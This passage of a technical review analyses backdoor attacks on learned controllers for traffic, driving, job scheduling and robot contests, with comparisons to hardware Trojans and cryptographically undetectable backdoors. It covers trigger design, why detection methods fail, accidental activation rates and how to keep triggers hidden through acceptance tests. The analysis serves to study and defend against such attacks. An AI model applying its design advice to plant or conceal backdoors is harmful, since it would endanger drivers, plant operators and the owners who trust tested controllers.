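Wang and colleagues also tried two existing methods for finding poisoned samples in the training data of classifiers. One, which uses spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the samples vary most and checks whether some lie unusually far along it, as poisoned samples often do in image data. Because a controller has no classes like "cat" or "dog", the team split the samples into those in which the car accelerated and those in which it braked, and examined each group. The trigger samples fell within the range of the genuine ones.

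The other method, activation clustering, examines the values inside the neural network just before its output. If a backdoored network processes triggers differently from ordinary inputs, these values should form two separate groups. The silhouette score measures how clearly data divide into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The poisoned data scored 0.75, which was not far enough above the genuine data's 0.74 to be a warning sign.

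The similar silhouette scores are less surprising given that the score is an average over all samples, only about 1% of which were triggers. The triggers would change it little unless they altered how the method grouped the other samples. However, plots of the groups also showed no separation between triggers and genuine samples. These results rule out two detection methods from 2018 for this controller, but not detection in general. Both methods also need the training data, which the owner of a purchased controller may never receive.

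### From the ring to a real road

The simulated ring road makes the attack easier. The simulated drivers all follow one model, nobody joins or leaves the road, and the attacker starts directly ahead of the automated car. On the single-lane ring, the attacker stays in front because no one can overtake. A program also sets the attacker's speed more precisely than a person could with a pedal. On the two-lane ring, the clean controller smooths traffic by changing lanes rapidly, which would make it harder for a real driver to stay in front. Wang and colleagues report a crash there but no success rate over repeated attempts.

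They also didn't measure how often the trigger occurs without an attacker causing it. On the ring, the rate is probably low because the controller keeps traffic steady, and steady traffic contains few abrupt differences in speed. Real roads have junctions, lorries and drivers who brake for no obvious reason, and any of these might produce a state close to the trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes one way an attacker can reduce accidental activations, by training the controller to behave normally in response to movements that resemble the trigger but don't match it.

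In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues later took the idea of a driver ahead as the trigger beyond simulation and made small laboratory robots crash. Their trigger, however, is a pattern of speeding up and slowing down rather than a single combination of values.

### Triggers and false reports at traffic signals

The ring road backdoor is in a vehicle, but *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes one in infrastructure. A learned signal controller normally tries to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around an intersection. The trigger is a "special drive behavior" by the attacker's vehicle, after which the controller considers only that vehicle's waiting time. The paper reports that the backdoor has a negligible effect on normal operation.

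This attacker benefits directly by waiting less and needs no access to the signal's equipment. The abstract doesn't define the behaviour, so the reported success gives little indication of how often other drivers might perform it by chance. That matters more at an intersection than on the ring, because every passing driver could activate the backdoor. An accidental activation might also be hard to notice, since the only visible effect could be one driver getting an early green light while others wait a little longer.

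False reports can give drivers a similar advantage without a backdoor. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies signals that count vehicles from the messages they send. A group of drivers has each car claim to be several cars, so the controller registers a longer queue than there is. This is a form of sensor spoofing that leaves the controller unaltered.

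Qu and colleagues simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 signalised intersections, and picked 30 vehicles at random to collude. Each colluding vehicle could claim to be up to ten vehicles. In one version, the colluding vehicles used reinforcement learning to decide what to report, without knowing how the signal controllers worked. The table gives average waiting times in seconds over five random selections of colluders.

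| What the 30 colluding vehicles report | Their waiting time | Other vehicles' waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| A random number | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always five vehicles | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| A number chosen by the learned strategy | 1.2 | 40.9 |

The learned strategy cut the colluders' waiting time by 92.5%, but always claiming to be ten vehicles achieved most of that reduction. The team estimates that 1,000 rounds of training, a third of the number it used, could take at least a year on real roads. The benefit per vehicle also shrank as the group grew, because colluders approaching the same intersection from different directions compete for the green light. Other drivers waited longer as a result of the attack, although their waiting times varied between selections, with standard deviations of about 8 to 13 seconds whenever the colluders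 lied.

Research on false reports has continued with a journal version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2023), published two years later, and *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), which concerns the same kind of deception. This research makes it harder to distinguish outsiders from attackers who can spoof sensors. A driver normally can't alter what a road sensor reports, but when a signal relies on messages from cars, every driver has a way to influence its measurements. Qu and colleagues note that the system could check each message against a certificate, but that a colluding car might carry several.

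Although drivers can gain this much from an unaltered controller, a backdoor would let one car benefit without recruiting a group or sending any false messages. Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification of connected vehicles as the fundamental protection against collusion. Certification would not stop a trigger that consists of real driving, because every message from the attacker's car would be true.

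## Sequences and timing as triggers

An attacker can also spread a trigger over time. For example, a customer can submit a large job right after a small one, or a driver can overtake and then slow down. Each step may look ordinary, so a check that examines one observation at a time, like the Mahalanobis distance check used on the ring road, could miss the sequence.

### A condition on several observations

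To look for a combination of values like the one on the ring road, a program needs only the current observation, o(t). A sequence trigger is a condition on the last N observations:

o(t − N + 1), …, o(t − 1), o(t).

No single observation reveals the trigger if each one in a triggering sequence also occurs in harmless sequences. Suppose a controller sees the sizes d₁, d₂ and d₃ of three successive jobs, and the trigger is a jump followed by a drop:

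d₂ − d₁ > a and d₂ − d₃ > b.

A large second job alone doesn't show that the trigger is present, because the first job could have been large too. *BehaviorGuard* also counts interactions between agents over several steps as sequential triggers, which would include one car repeatedly cutting in front of another.

### Why the controller needs memory

A controller without memory computes its action from the current observation alone, a(t) = π(o(t)). If the same observation can end both a triggering sequence and a harmless one, this controller has to respond to both in the same way. To tell them apart, it needs internal values h that carry information forward from earlier steps:

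h(t) = g(h(t − 1), o(t)), and a(t) = π(h(t)).

Two common types of recurrent neural network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit, learn which information from earlier steps to keep and which to discard.

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, showed that a controller with memory can keep responding to a trigger after it disappears. Their LSTM controller crosses a grid to a destination while avoiding holes. After a trigger patch had been visible for a single step, the controller headed for a different destination chosen by the attacker and kept going there. A few of its internal values shifted when the patch appeared and stayed shifted. When the team changed those values by hand, the controller switched destinations but still avoided the holes.

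The same mechanism can activate a backdoor by accident. On one larger grid with no holes, the backdoored controller went to the attacker's destination even though no patch had appeared, because a series of ordinary observations had shifted the same internal values. Yang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could delay the response until the controller faces an important decision. An engineer who examined only the moments before such a failure would miss the trigger.

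*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with such a delay. The controller sees an object at the start of a corridor and must pick the matching one at the far end, when the first is out of view. One trigger, a colour pattern on the wall beside the starting point, makes the controller pick the wrong object many steps later. The team analysed only controllers that scored 100% both with and without the trigger, so the results show that such a backdoor can work but not how often attempts to plant one succeed.

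*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) avoids mentioning history in its formal definition by dividing states into normal and triggered ones. The current state then includes whether the trigger has occurred, so the controller needs nothing else. A real controller can use this information only if it has a memory of the trigger or if its current observation contains some trace of it. Physical plants often leave such traces. For example, if a server room is still warm after the servers' power has dropped, the servers were probably busy a short time ago. A controller without memory could respond to that past load, but its trigger would then be the combination of high temperature and low power in a single observation.

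### An opponent's actions as the trigger

On the ring road, the driver ahead activated the backdoor without touching the automated car's sensors, but the method relied on well-understood traffic physics. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by using an opponent's actions as the trigger in simulated contests between two robots. The opponent could affect what the victim observed only through its own movements, and it triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while. The table gives the victim's results as percentages of 1,000 games per condition, and the remaining games were ties.

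| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to a line, four-legged robots | 49.9 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Race to a line, two-legged robots | 47.1 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| Getting past a blocker | 49.9 | 17.0 | 50.1 | 83.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

The victim's win rate fell in every game, by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the two-legged race, it also lost less often and ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, so the trigger mostly stopped the victim from winning and seldom made the opponent win.

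Longer triggers usually worked better. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for 5 steps and 5.0% when it stood still for 100. Observers notice a long pause more easily, so the attacker wants a short trigger and a lasting response. The victim's memory limits how long it can keep responding after the trigger. According to *BACKDOORL*, an LSTM gradually loses information and retains it for hundreds of steps at most. *BACKDOORL* therefore trained the victim to lose quickly once triggered, which took 12–51% fewer steps than standing still and waiting to be beaten.

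*BLAST* (2025) applies the idea to cooperating teams. An opposing player moves one unit in a set pattern over several steps, and a single backdoored team member responds with actions that make the whole team lose.

### A customer's jobs as the trigger

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied sequence triggers to computing infrastructure in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker is a cloud customer who submits a series of jobs, which requires no access to the provider's systems.

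The simulated service has ten virtual machines, five suited to heavy computation and five to moving data. A learned controller assigns each arriving job to one of them. It observes the job's type and size and the waiting time at nine of the machines, but not the tenth. Its reward is higher when jobs finish sooner. Each run contains 1,000 jobs, which arrive at random at average rates of 10 to 30 per second. The controller has an LSTM, so its choice for one job can depend on earlier jobs.

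Each trigger is a set of limits on the differences between jobs in a sequence of four to six. For example, a trigger might require the second job to be larger than the first, and the third to be smaller than the second, each by an amount within a specified narrow range. In three of the four triggers, one pair of jobs differs so much in size that at least one of them must be two or more standard deviations from the average. But about one job in 20 is that unusual anyway, so a job's size alone would be weak evidence of a trigger.

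These triggers lie in the external inputs v of the control loop, so the scheduler can't prevent them from occurring.

Once triggered, the backdoored scheduler assigns jobs badly for three to seven steps and then returns to normal. Yu and colleagues limited the duration because a permanent change, like the one in the grid experiment, would be easier to notice. They also kept the trigger and the response to ten steps or fewer, since an LSTM needs a larger network and longer training to remember more steps. The table gives their results for each trigger, averaged over five arrival rates. Clean performance is the backdoored scheduler's reward as a percentage of a normal scheduler's.

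| Conditions in the trigger | Jobs in the trigger | Planted duration (steps) | Attack success rate (%) | Clean performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" only | 4 | 7 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| "And" only | 6 | 3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Includes "or" | 4 | 4 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Includes "if-then" | 5 | 6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Yu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.5% and clean performance of 97.8%. Their detailed results average to 97.8% for success rate and 97.5% for clean performance, but the difference is too small to matter.

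The trigger with an "if-then" condition was the hardest to learn, because the controller has to remember the result of one comparison to know which later comparison applies. Training took longer to settle than for the other triggers, and at the lowest arrival rate the success rate was only 91%. A larger network helped, especially one with more LSTM layers. An "or" condition also makes learning harder, because it splits the triggering sequences into separate groups and the controller has to learn each one. The evidence for this second effect is weak, since the success rates differ by only about a percentage point and the triggers also differ in length and planted duration.

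The success rate is less impressive than it looks because Yu and colleagues count any drop in the scheduler's performance while the trigger is present as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the scheduler take one particular action. They also measure this drop without comparing it to a clean scheduler that receives the same jobs, so the measure doesn't meet the third condition of Kiourti and colleagues.

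The possible harm was also small because the service had plenty of spare capacity. An average job takes 0.1 seconds on a suitable machine, so ten machines can handle about 100 jobs per second, at least three times the tested rates. Suppose jobs arrived at 30 per second and the backdoored scheduler sent seven average jobs in a row to one suitable, idle machine. The seventh job would arrive 0.2 seconds after the first, but the first six would keep the machine busy until 0.6 seconds after the first arrived, so the seventh would wait an extra 0.4 seconds. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the effect grew when they raised the arrival rate or lengthened the planted duration, and that two attacks close together delayed jobs more than one.

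Yu and colleagues wrote each trigger into successive jobs, as though the attacker's requests always arrived together, with no other customer's jobs between them. At 10 to 30 jobs per second, a sequence of four to six jobs takes roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and a single job from another customer in the middle would change the differences between consecutive jobs. They didn't test this, so their success rate applies only when the complete trigger has reached the scheduler.

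### A few seconds of driving

*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) used a nearby car's manoeuvres as the trigger for a backdoor in an automated car's controller. The trigger combines the two cars' relative positions and speeds with a series of driving actions by the attacker. In one version, the attacker starts ahead in the next lane, moves in front of the automated car, stays there briefly, then moves back and slows down. The backdoored controller then acts to cause a crash.

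They tested this on a simulated four-lane highway, on a two-way road where the automated car overtakes through oncoming traffic, and at a roundabout. On the two-way road, the attacker's car is two cars ahead of the automated car, which hits the car between them. The attacker's car is not involved in the collision, so investigators would have little reason to suspect its driver.

The experiment also provides the best evidence on the role of memory, because Yu and Liu planted the same backdoors in three kinds of network. One had only an attention mechanism, which weighs how much each surrounding car matters, and another had only memory. Their own design had both and also received the controller's previous action and reward. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, first without the trigger and then with it.

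| Scenario | Attention, no memory | Memory, no attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trigger A | 7 → 4 | 16 → 39 | 4 → 100 |
| Highway, trigger B | 6 → 5 | 18 → 33 | 2 → 100 |
| Two-way road | 0 → 0 | 16 → 64 | 4 → 100 |
| Roundabout | 36 → 31 | 54 → 79 | 24 → 98.5 |

Yu and Liu report a success rate of up to 31% for the network without memory, but it crashed no more often with the trigger than without it. The two crash rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the one with the trigger counts only crashes within the planted duration. Even so, there is no sign that this network learned the backdoor. The attack partly worked on the network with memory alone and almost always succeeded on the one with memory and attention. The network with both also generally drove best, and the backdoor changed its average reward by at most 3.1% when the trigger was absent. An owner who chose a controller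 for its performance would therefore have chosen the one most capable of learning this backdoor.

Yu and Liu also tried the two detection methods that had failed on the ring road, and both failed again. They explain that each poisoned sample is only one step in a longer pattern, so examining samples separately reveals nothing unusual.

The simulation made the attacker's task easier than it would be on a road. In runs with an attack, the program searched for a car that was already in a suitable position with enough space around it, then took control of that car. A real attacker has one car and must first get it into position.

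### Several cars and their near misses

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes three triggers that each require two attacking cars to coordinate. In the first, they pass the automated car at the same time, one on each side. In the second, one passes while the other overtakes. In the third, one brakes ahead while the other overtakes. The automated car responds by suddenly turning left or braking.

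Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must happen and when, such as "the car enters this area within these seconds". The researchers used it to define each manoeuvre and to score simulated attempts. An attempt that meets the definition gets a positive score, and the score is lower the further an attempt falls short. They then added successful manoeuvres to the recorded driving that the controllers learned from.

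The table shows the percentage of 100 trips in which the automated car failed to reach its destination safely when the planted action was a left turn. It covers the learning method the researchers used for most of their tests.

| Route | Clean controller | Simultaneous pass | Pass and overtake | Brake and overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Medium | 23 | 100 | 89 | 73 |
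| Hard | 18 | 100 | 100 | 56 |

The trigger that needed the most coordination was the least effective, just as the "if-then" trigger was the least effective in the job scheduler. Other learning methods gave more varied results. A method that imitates recorded driving failed on 31% of hard trips with the trigger and 35% without it, which suggests that the backdoor had no effect on that method.

Early versions of the backdoor also responded to manoeuvres that resembled the trigger. A controller trained to react to two cars passing together would react when only one passed. The multi-vehicle study reduced this problem by also training the controller to drive normally during these near misses. Near misses caused failures on 78–100% of trips without this training and on 0–13% with it, which is no higher than a clean controller's failure rate on the same routes. The real triggers worked as well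 as before.

That improvement may not extend to every near miss. The researchers appear to have tested the controller with the same starting positions and speeds that produced the training near misses. Those near misses also all fell short of the trigger's definition by a set margin, so the controller had no examples of attempts that only just failed. When the researchers narrowed the margin, the simultaneous pass caused failures on 91% of easy trips instead of 100%. Near-miss training makes the trigger less tolerant, so an attacker gets fewer accidental activations but must perform the manoeuvre more precisely.

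Ashcraft and colleagues had the same difficulty with their coloured walls. Their backdoored controllers often picked the wrong object when the pattern was only similar to the trigger, so they made half of the normal training examples near misses. This reduced unwanted activations and improved the controllers' overall performance. An attacker could therefore use this method for almost any trigger, not just those involving cars or sequences.

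The researchers could not train the driving controllers' backdoor to activate only when the two cars passed at a particular speed. It activated anywhere between 25 and 80 miles per hour, even after they added near misses at other speeds. The controllers' input may explain why. It consists of 259 values that describe the current moment, including distances to surrounding objects, and the researchers mention no record of earlier moments. A single set of distances doesn't show how fast another car is moving. If the controllers had no memory, they were probably responding to how the cars were arranged at the end of the manoeuvre, rather than to the whole sequence the attackers had to perform.

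### From traffic to slow industrial processes

None of these experiments involved a slow process such as cooling a building or purifying gas. Their memory limits are counted in control steps, so the equivalent time depends on the controller. Ten steps take a second or less in the job scheduler, but 20 to 50 minutes in the data-centre controller that Zhan and colleagues tested, where each step lasts two to five minutes. An LSTM that can retain a short manoeuvre in traffic could in principle retain a change in server load for most of an hour.

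This is of limited help to an outsider. A trigger of four to six steps would take roughly 8 to 30 minutes in the data centre, and the outsider would have to keep the load following the planned sequence throughout. Faster changes would be no use, because the controller might never register a burst of jobs that started and finished between two observations. The job scheduler receives each request separately, whereas a cooling controller receives only the total power drawn by everyone's jobs, so other customers' jobs would obscure the small, exact differences that the scheduler's triggers require. A broad pattern, such as a large rise followed by a fall, would be easier to produce, but ordinary use would also produce it more often.

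The job-scheduling experiment is the most relevant to industrial plants, because its trigger is part of the demand that the controller has to accept. Near-miss training should also work in plants, since it requires only examples of harmless load patterns that resemble the trigger, and operating records may already contain some. The method would be more useful to attackers who can set the measured value exactly, as a cloud customer can set the size of a job, than to those who can only raise or lower a shared total.

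The crash rates are weak evidence about slow plants, because one wrong turn can destroy a car within seconds, while one step of bad cooling may hardly warm the room. But the same number of steps also lasts much longer in a slow plant. Three to seven steps of bad scheduling delayed jobs by a fraction of a second, whereas in the data centre they would mean 6 to 35 minutes of bad cooling. That might be long enough to overheat equipment, but it also gives alarms, conventional controllers and operators time to respond.

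A controller without memory can't respond to a sequence that leaves no trace in its current observation, so an owner can rule out many triggers by confirming that the design has no recurrent network and doesn't feed in earlier readings. This protection is weaker in slow plants, where heat, pressure and stored material can preserve traces of past events for hours. Removing memory could also make the controller perform worse, as it did in some of Yu and Liu's driving tests. If the controller needs memory, testers have to search through sequences as well as single observations, and the number of possible sequences grows with every added step.

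## How rare a trigger must be to stay hidden

Every accidental activation of a backdoor gives the owner a chance to notice that something is wrong, and one during acceptance testing could end the attack before it begins. An attacker therefore wants a low natural activation rate. How low depends on how long the owner tests the controller and how long the backdoor must stay hidden afterward.

### Counting accidental activations

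Let p be the natural activation rate per control step, the probability that the trigger is present at a given step when nobody is causing it. Over N steps, the expected number of steps with the trigger present is Np. If the steps are independent, each one is free of the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that a whole test passes without an activation is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np).

The data-centre trial of Zhan and colleagues lasted about 2,000 hours, or 24,000 five-minute steps. A trigger that appeared in one step in 10,000 would be expected 2.4 times in such a trial, with a 9% chance of not appearing at all. A trigger ten times rarer would have a 79% chance of not appearing.

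An owner has the opposite problem of estimating how high p could be when a test produces no activations. If there are none in N independent steps, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and any higher p would have produced at least one activation with a probability of more than 95%. A test therefore excludes only triggers that occur on average more than once in a third of its length. For a 2,000-hour test, that is about once every four weeks.

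The rule assumes that testers recognise every activation. If they notice only a tenth of activations, the upper bound on p is ten times higher. If testers see no temperature violations in the data centre, they have some evidence that no planted action overheated the room, but little evidence that none wasted electricity.

For a trigger to have a 95% chance of staying dormant through a test of N steps, the attacker needs p to be about 0.05/N or less, which is 60 times lower than the owner's bound of 3/N from the rule of three. Staying dormant for ten years of five-minute steps with the same confidence would require a p of about one in 20 million. An attacker might accept a higher rate after the test, since operators could mistake an occasional activation for a fault.

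### Why the steps are not independent

Successive observations from a plant are similar, so a trigger that is present at one step is often still present at the next. Wang and colleagues point out that the ring-road crash trigger, once active, stays active until the cars collide. Persistence doesn't change the expected number of triggered steps, but it groups them into fewer episodes, so a test is more likely to miss them all. If an episode lasts L steps on average, there are about Np/L episodes, and the chance that a test contains none is closer to e^(−Np/L). If the trigger that appeared in one data-centre step in 10,000 lasted an hour each time, or 12 steps, the trial would miss it 82% of the time instead of 9%.

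Seasonal changes in p cause a different error. A trigger that needs hot weather might occur ten times each summer. A test from October to March would contain no occurrences, although the yearly average rate would predict five in six months and less than a 1% chance of none. More winter data would not help, just as more weekday tests would not reveal a trigger that occurs only at weekends.

Operating conditions can also change permanently. A new tenant may double the load in a server room, or a road closure may send lorries through a quiet junction. The natural activation rate depends on both the controller and its surroundings, so a bound estimated from last year's operation may not hold this year. An attacker who knows the conditions of the acceptance test can also choose a trigger that does not occur under them.

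### A worked example from the job scheduler

The job-scheduling experiment of Yu and colleagues is simple enough to calculate p directly. Job sizes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 million instructions and a standard deviation of 20 million. The first of the four triggers sets limits on the differences between four successive jobs. These are most plausibly differences in job size, although Yu and colleagues don't say so explicitly, because the job type that the scheduler observes has only two values and the waiting times depend on the scheduler's own choices. The calculation also assumes that jobs are independent.

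Under these assumptions, the probability density of a particular set of differences between four jobs is

e^(−S/2σ²) / (2(2πσ²)^(3/2)),

where σ is 20 and S is the sum of the squared distances of the four jobs from their own average. Integrating this numerically over all the differences that satisfy the trigger gives p ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.4 in 100 million for each window of four jobs.

The trigger is rare mostly because it requires a large jump in size. If limits of the same width were centred on four equal jobs, about one window in 8,000 would match, or one every six or seven minutes at 20 jobs per second. Centring them on the large jump makes a match about 9,000 times rarer.

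A run of 1,000 jobs contains 997 windows, so the expected number of accidental matches is 0.000014, or about one in every 70,000 runs. The windows overlap, but this doesn't affect the expected number. By the rule of three, a run without a match excludes only rates above 0.3% per window, some 200,000 times higher than the calculated rate. In continuous service at 20 jobs per second, the trigger would appear by chance about once every 41 days. An owner would have to watch for about four months to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

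The same calculation for the other three triggers gives very different rates.

| Conditions in the trigger | Jobs in the trigger | Accidental matches per 100 million windows | Average time between matches at 20 jobs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" only | 4 | 1.4 | 41 days |
| Includes "or" | 4 | 15 | 4 days |
| Includes "if-then" | 5 | 35 | 40 hours |
| "And" only | 6 | 0.08 | 2 years |

The six-job trigger is the rarest because it has narrow limits and combines more conditions. An "or" adds a second way to satisfy the trigger by chance, which here accounts for three-quarters of the matches. The "if-then" trigger, which had the lowest success rate in the experiment, would also activate most often by accident. Nearly all its matches come from the branch that requires a moderate rise in job size, since the other branch requires a very large drop.

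These rates depend heavily on the assumptions. If the standard deviation of job sizes rose by 10%, from 20 to 22, the first trigger would occur 3.6 times as often, or about every 11 days. The scheduler may also respond to sequences slightly outside the intended limits, which Yu and colleagues don't report testing. If it had learned limits twice as wide as intended, the rate would be at least eight times as high. Real customers also run the same programs repeatedly rather than drawing job sizes at random, so a given pattern of sizes might recur every night or never occur.

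### What three short runs can exclude

For the ring road, p can't be calculated this way, because the speeds and gaps come from a simulation with no simple formula. The only evidence is the three 400-second runs without an attack, totaling 1,200 seconds. Wang and colleagues compared rewards for these runs but didn't report the number of activations. But a crash stops all the traffic on the ring, so the nearly identical rewards make it very likely that no crash occurred.

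Even so, the rule of three excludes only rates above one accidental activation per 400 seconds, so the test is consistent with a backdoor that activates by accident nine times per hour of driving.

The true bound is probably weaker. The clean controller needed about 50 seconds to smooth the traffic. If the backdoored one did too, only about 150 of the 1,200 seconds contained varied traffic, and the test excludes only rates above one in 50 seconds for such traffic. The remaining 1,050 seconds mostly repeat one observation, that steady flow doesn't activate the backdoor. To show that accidental crashes happen less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester would need 3,000 hours of representative driving without one.

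### Rare is not the same as inconspicuous

An attacker wants a trigger that is both rare, so it seldom occurs by chance, and inconspicuous, so it passes whatever check the owner applies. An extreme value is rare but conspicuous, while a value near the middle of the normal data passes every check but may come up several times a day.

Triggers that use combinations or sequences of inputs ease this conflict. In the most likely sequence that satisfies the scheduler's first trigger, no job is more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean. About 15 in every 1,000 ordinary jobs are at least that unusual, so a range check strict enough to reject the attacker's jobs would also reject many legitimate ones.

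Checking all four jobs together works better but still raises too many false alarms. Every match has a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least 16.4 from the average window, and about one ordinary window in 400 is that far out. At 20 jobs per second, an alarm set to catch every match would go off about every 20 seconds, with nearly 180,000 false alarms for each accidental match.

The ring-road triggers are also inconspicuous by this measure, but whether they are rare is unknown. Their p could be zero, or high enough to expose the backdoor within a day.

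### The same problem in computer chips

Designers of hardware Trojans, malicious circuits hidden in a chip, faced this conflict earlier. Buyers test a chip before using it, so the Trojan must stay inactive during the tests but still respond when the attacker wants it to. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a processor with such a circuit, which gives an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system.

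Its trigger is a capacitor connected to a wire in the processor. Each time the wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and between switches the charge leaks away. Only a rapid burst of switching charges it enough to activate the Trojan. The team looked for wires that ordinary software seldom switches and found that about 3% had almost no activity while a benchmark program ran. They chose one that signals a division by zero. Normal programs have no reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but anyone who can run a program on the chip can write one that does.

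A second version needs bursts of activity on two wires, one for signed and one for unsigned division. A legitimate program might keep either wire busy, but few programs alternate quickly between the two. Requiring both makes the trigger rarer without requiring anything extreme, as with the combinations of speeds and gaps on the ring road.

Both versions worked on all 10 chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never set either version off. Five programs are weak statistical evidence. By the exact form of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), the test rules out only that more than 45% of comparable programs would activate the Trojan. Running each program at six temperatures adds little, because the program does the same divisions each time. The mechanism is better evidence, because the rate at which a program divides by zero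 can be checked directly.

Yang and colleagues describe the trade-off that also affects plants. Requiring faster or longer switching reduces accidental activations, but small differences between chips can then make the trigger impossible to activate on some. In one of their tests, two of the ten chips no longer responded when the wire switched more slowly. Heat also makes the charge leak faster, so a hot chip needs more switching than a cold one. An attacker could therefore tune the Trojan to work only in the cold, and a test at room temperature would never find it.

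A2 largely avoids the conflict because its trigger is easy to produce deliberately and serves no other purpose. The attacker also has precise control, since no other user's program interferes with the loop while it runs. An attacker who shares a cooling system or a road with thousands of others must find an action that is just as easy and otherwise pointless, with far less control over the result.

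### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A sufficiently rare trigger is unlikely to be activated by accident, but an owner can also try to find a backdoor by searching for its trigger or inspecting the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that neither method would work for some backdoors in classifiers.

In their definition, whoever plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that lets them change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

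One proof shows that a backdoor can stay hidden from testers who can query the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The backdoored model in effect checks whether its input contains a valid signature and misbehaves only if it does. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original model would amount to forging a signature. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help a tester produce a new one.

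Another proof covers testers who have the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting this would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that triggered inputs must have vanishing density in the normal data, or the backdoored model would be measurably less accurate. This is the most extreme case of the condition on Np, where p is so small that Np is negligible for any test an owner could run.

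The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. A backdoor built on a broken scheme would lose its guarantee, but the first proof needs only one secure signature scheme, so an attacker could use another.

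The result for random Fourier features assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. That assumption depends on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that attack some lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these algorithms exploit an algebraic structure that makes some lattices more convenient to use, and that they become faster than older attacks only at sizes far beyond those in use. Continuous Learning With Errors depends on lattices without that structure. For these, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, judges that the findings support security against quantum computers, so the assumption still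 stands. The lattice findings don't affect the result for single-layer networks, which depends on the hardness of a different problem, finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random network.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that limits how far such results apply to the backdoors in published experiments. The theorem covers backdoors that an attacker plants only by mislabelling training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model the trigger rule from those examples, a defender can run the same procedure on the same number of labelled examples and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The theorem does not apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which use the model's weights or the randomness of its training instead of labels.

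The ring-road backdoor, which Wang and colleagues planted with relabelled samples, resembles the kind that Kaneko analyses. The theorem is of limited help to a defender because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and a rare trigger provides almost none.

Signature-based triggers would also be difficult to use in a plant. A signature must be exact, and an outsider who shifts a temperature or traffic flow can't control the last digits of a noisy sensor reading. Numbers that customers submit directly, such as job sizes, may be an exception. When a trigger passes through physical equipment, the controller must accept a range of values, and ordinary operation will sometimes fall within that range. The scheduler's first trigger has about a 1 in 2^26 (67 million)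 chance of occurring in a given window, while cryptographers usually aim for 1 in 2^128 or lower.

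## How reliably an outsider can bring a trigger about

A trigger that ordinary operation almost never produces is useful to an outsider only if they can produce it themselves. Attack success rates don't measure this ability, because they count only cases where the trigger is already present.

### Inducibility

Inducibility is the probability, per attempt, that the observation falls within the trigger's tolerance. If A is the set of observations close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, and u is what the outsider does, the inducibility is

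q = P( o(t) is in A at some step of the attempt, given u ).

A value of q applies only to a particular outsider, so it has to be reported with which inputs that person can move, how accurately, and how long one attempt lasts. It also has to be compared with how often the trigger appears when the outsider does nothing. If a trigger appears by itself on half of all days, an outsider who gets it on 55% of days has contributed very little.

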